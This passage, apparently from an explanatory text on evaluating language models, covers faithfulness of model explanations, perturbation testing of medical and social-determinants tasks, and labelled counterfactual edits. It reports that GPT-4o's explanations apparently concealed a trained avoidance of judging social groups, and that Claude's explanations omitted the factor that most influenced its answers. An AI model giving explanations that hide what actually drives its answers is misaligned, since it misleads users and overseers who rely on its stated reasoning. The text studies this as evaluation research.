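| What the men were doing | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| The event they had signed up for | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Their wealth | 0.64 | 0.00 |

The plain correlation across the three points is −0.5. Matton and colleagues report −0.34 because their statistical model also uses data from other questions to stabilize the estimate. The 90% interval is still wide, from −0.92 to 0.28.

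GPT-4o almost always answered that the question could not be decided because it was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth from the question, GPT-4o often chose the man asking for help, although the question was just as ambiguous. Matton and colleagues suggest that safety training had taught the model to avoid judgements about social groups, and that its explanations concealed this. GPT-3.5 scored much better on the same question (0.72), even though wealth affected its answers too (0.28) and almost never appeared in its explanations (0.02).

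On medical exam questions, faithfulness averaged 0.50 for GPT-3.5, 0.34 for GPT-4o and 0.30 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The intervals overlap widely and each average comes from only 30 questions, so the ranking is uncertain. In one question, a young woman with signs of an eating disorder had collapsed. Her mental state on arrival affected Claude's answers more than any other concept (an effect of 0.32), but Claude's explanations never mentioned it. They nearly always cited her vital signs, which had an effect of 0.07. Her mental state may well be a sound reason for the answer, but a doctor who relied on the explanations would not know to check it.

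A low score can be unimportant when the effects are all small. In the same case, the effects reported for GPT-4o were all between 0.02 and 0.04, and a correlation among such small numbers may have little practical meaning. The method also works less well with linked concepts, since removing one may change nothing if another implies it. Because GPT-4o both rewrote the questions and interpreted the explanations, some errors in the edits ended up in the results.

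### Reading the surprising cases

A bulk test reduces its results to a percentage, so the tester can miss unexpected results that would be obvious when editing a single heartbeat. Suppose a physician reads the 40 messages whose advice changed after a typing error. In ten of them, the program that added the errors had swapped two digits and turned a dose of 15 milligrams into 51, so the model was right to change its advice. Not counting these ten as failures lowers the failure rate from 8% to 6%. The physician should also read a random sample of the messages that passed, because some may contain the same kind of altered dose, and the model should have changed its advice for those too.

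Averages can also hide where the failures are. *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* inserted a patient's race or gender into sentences from which ChatGPT had to identify social circumstances, such as employment or housing. ChatGPT classified the original and edited sentences differently in 21.5% of pairs overall, but in 27 of the 48 pairs (56%) about social support. The 95% interval for social support is 42% to 70%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with so few pairs.

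Gardner and colleagues recommend labelling each edit by type before running the model, which makes such clusters easier to find. Using these labels, they found that on questions that required reasoning about numbers in a passage, a model scored 67.5 when an edit added a step of reasoning but 47.3 when it changed the order of events. Someone who knows the task has to choose the labels, and they cover only the differences that person expected. A bulk test of age, race and gender, for example, would have missed the effect of the officer's identity number in the MIT students' model of police stops.
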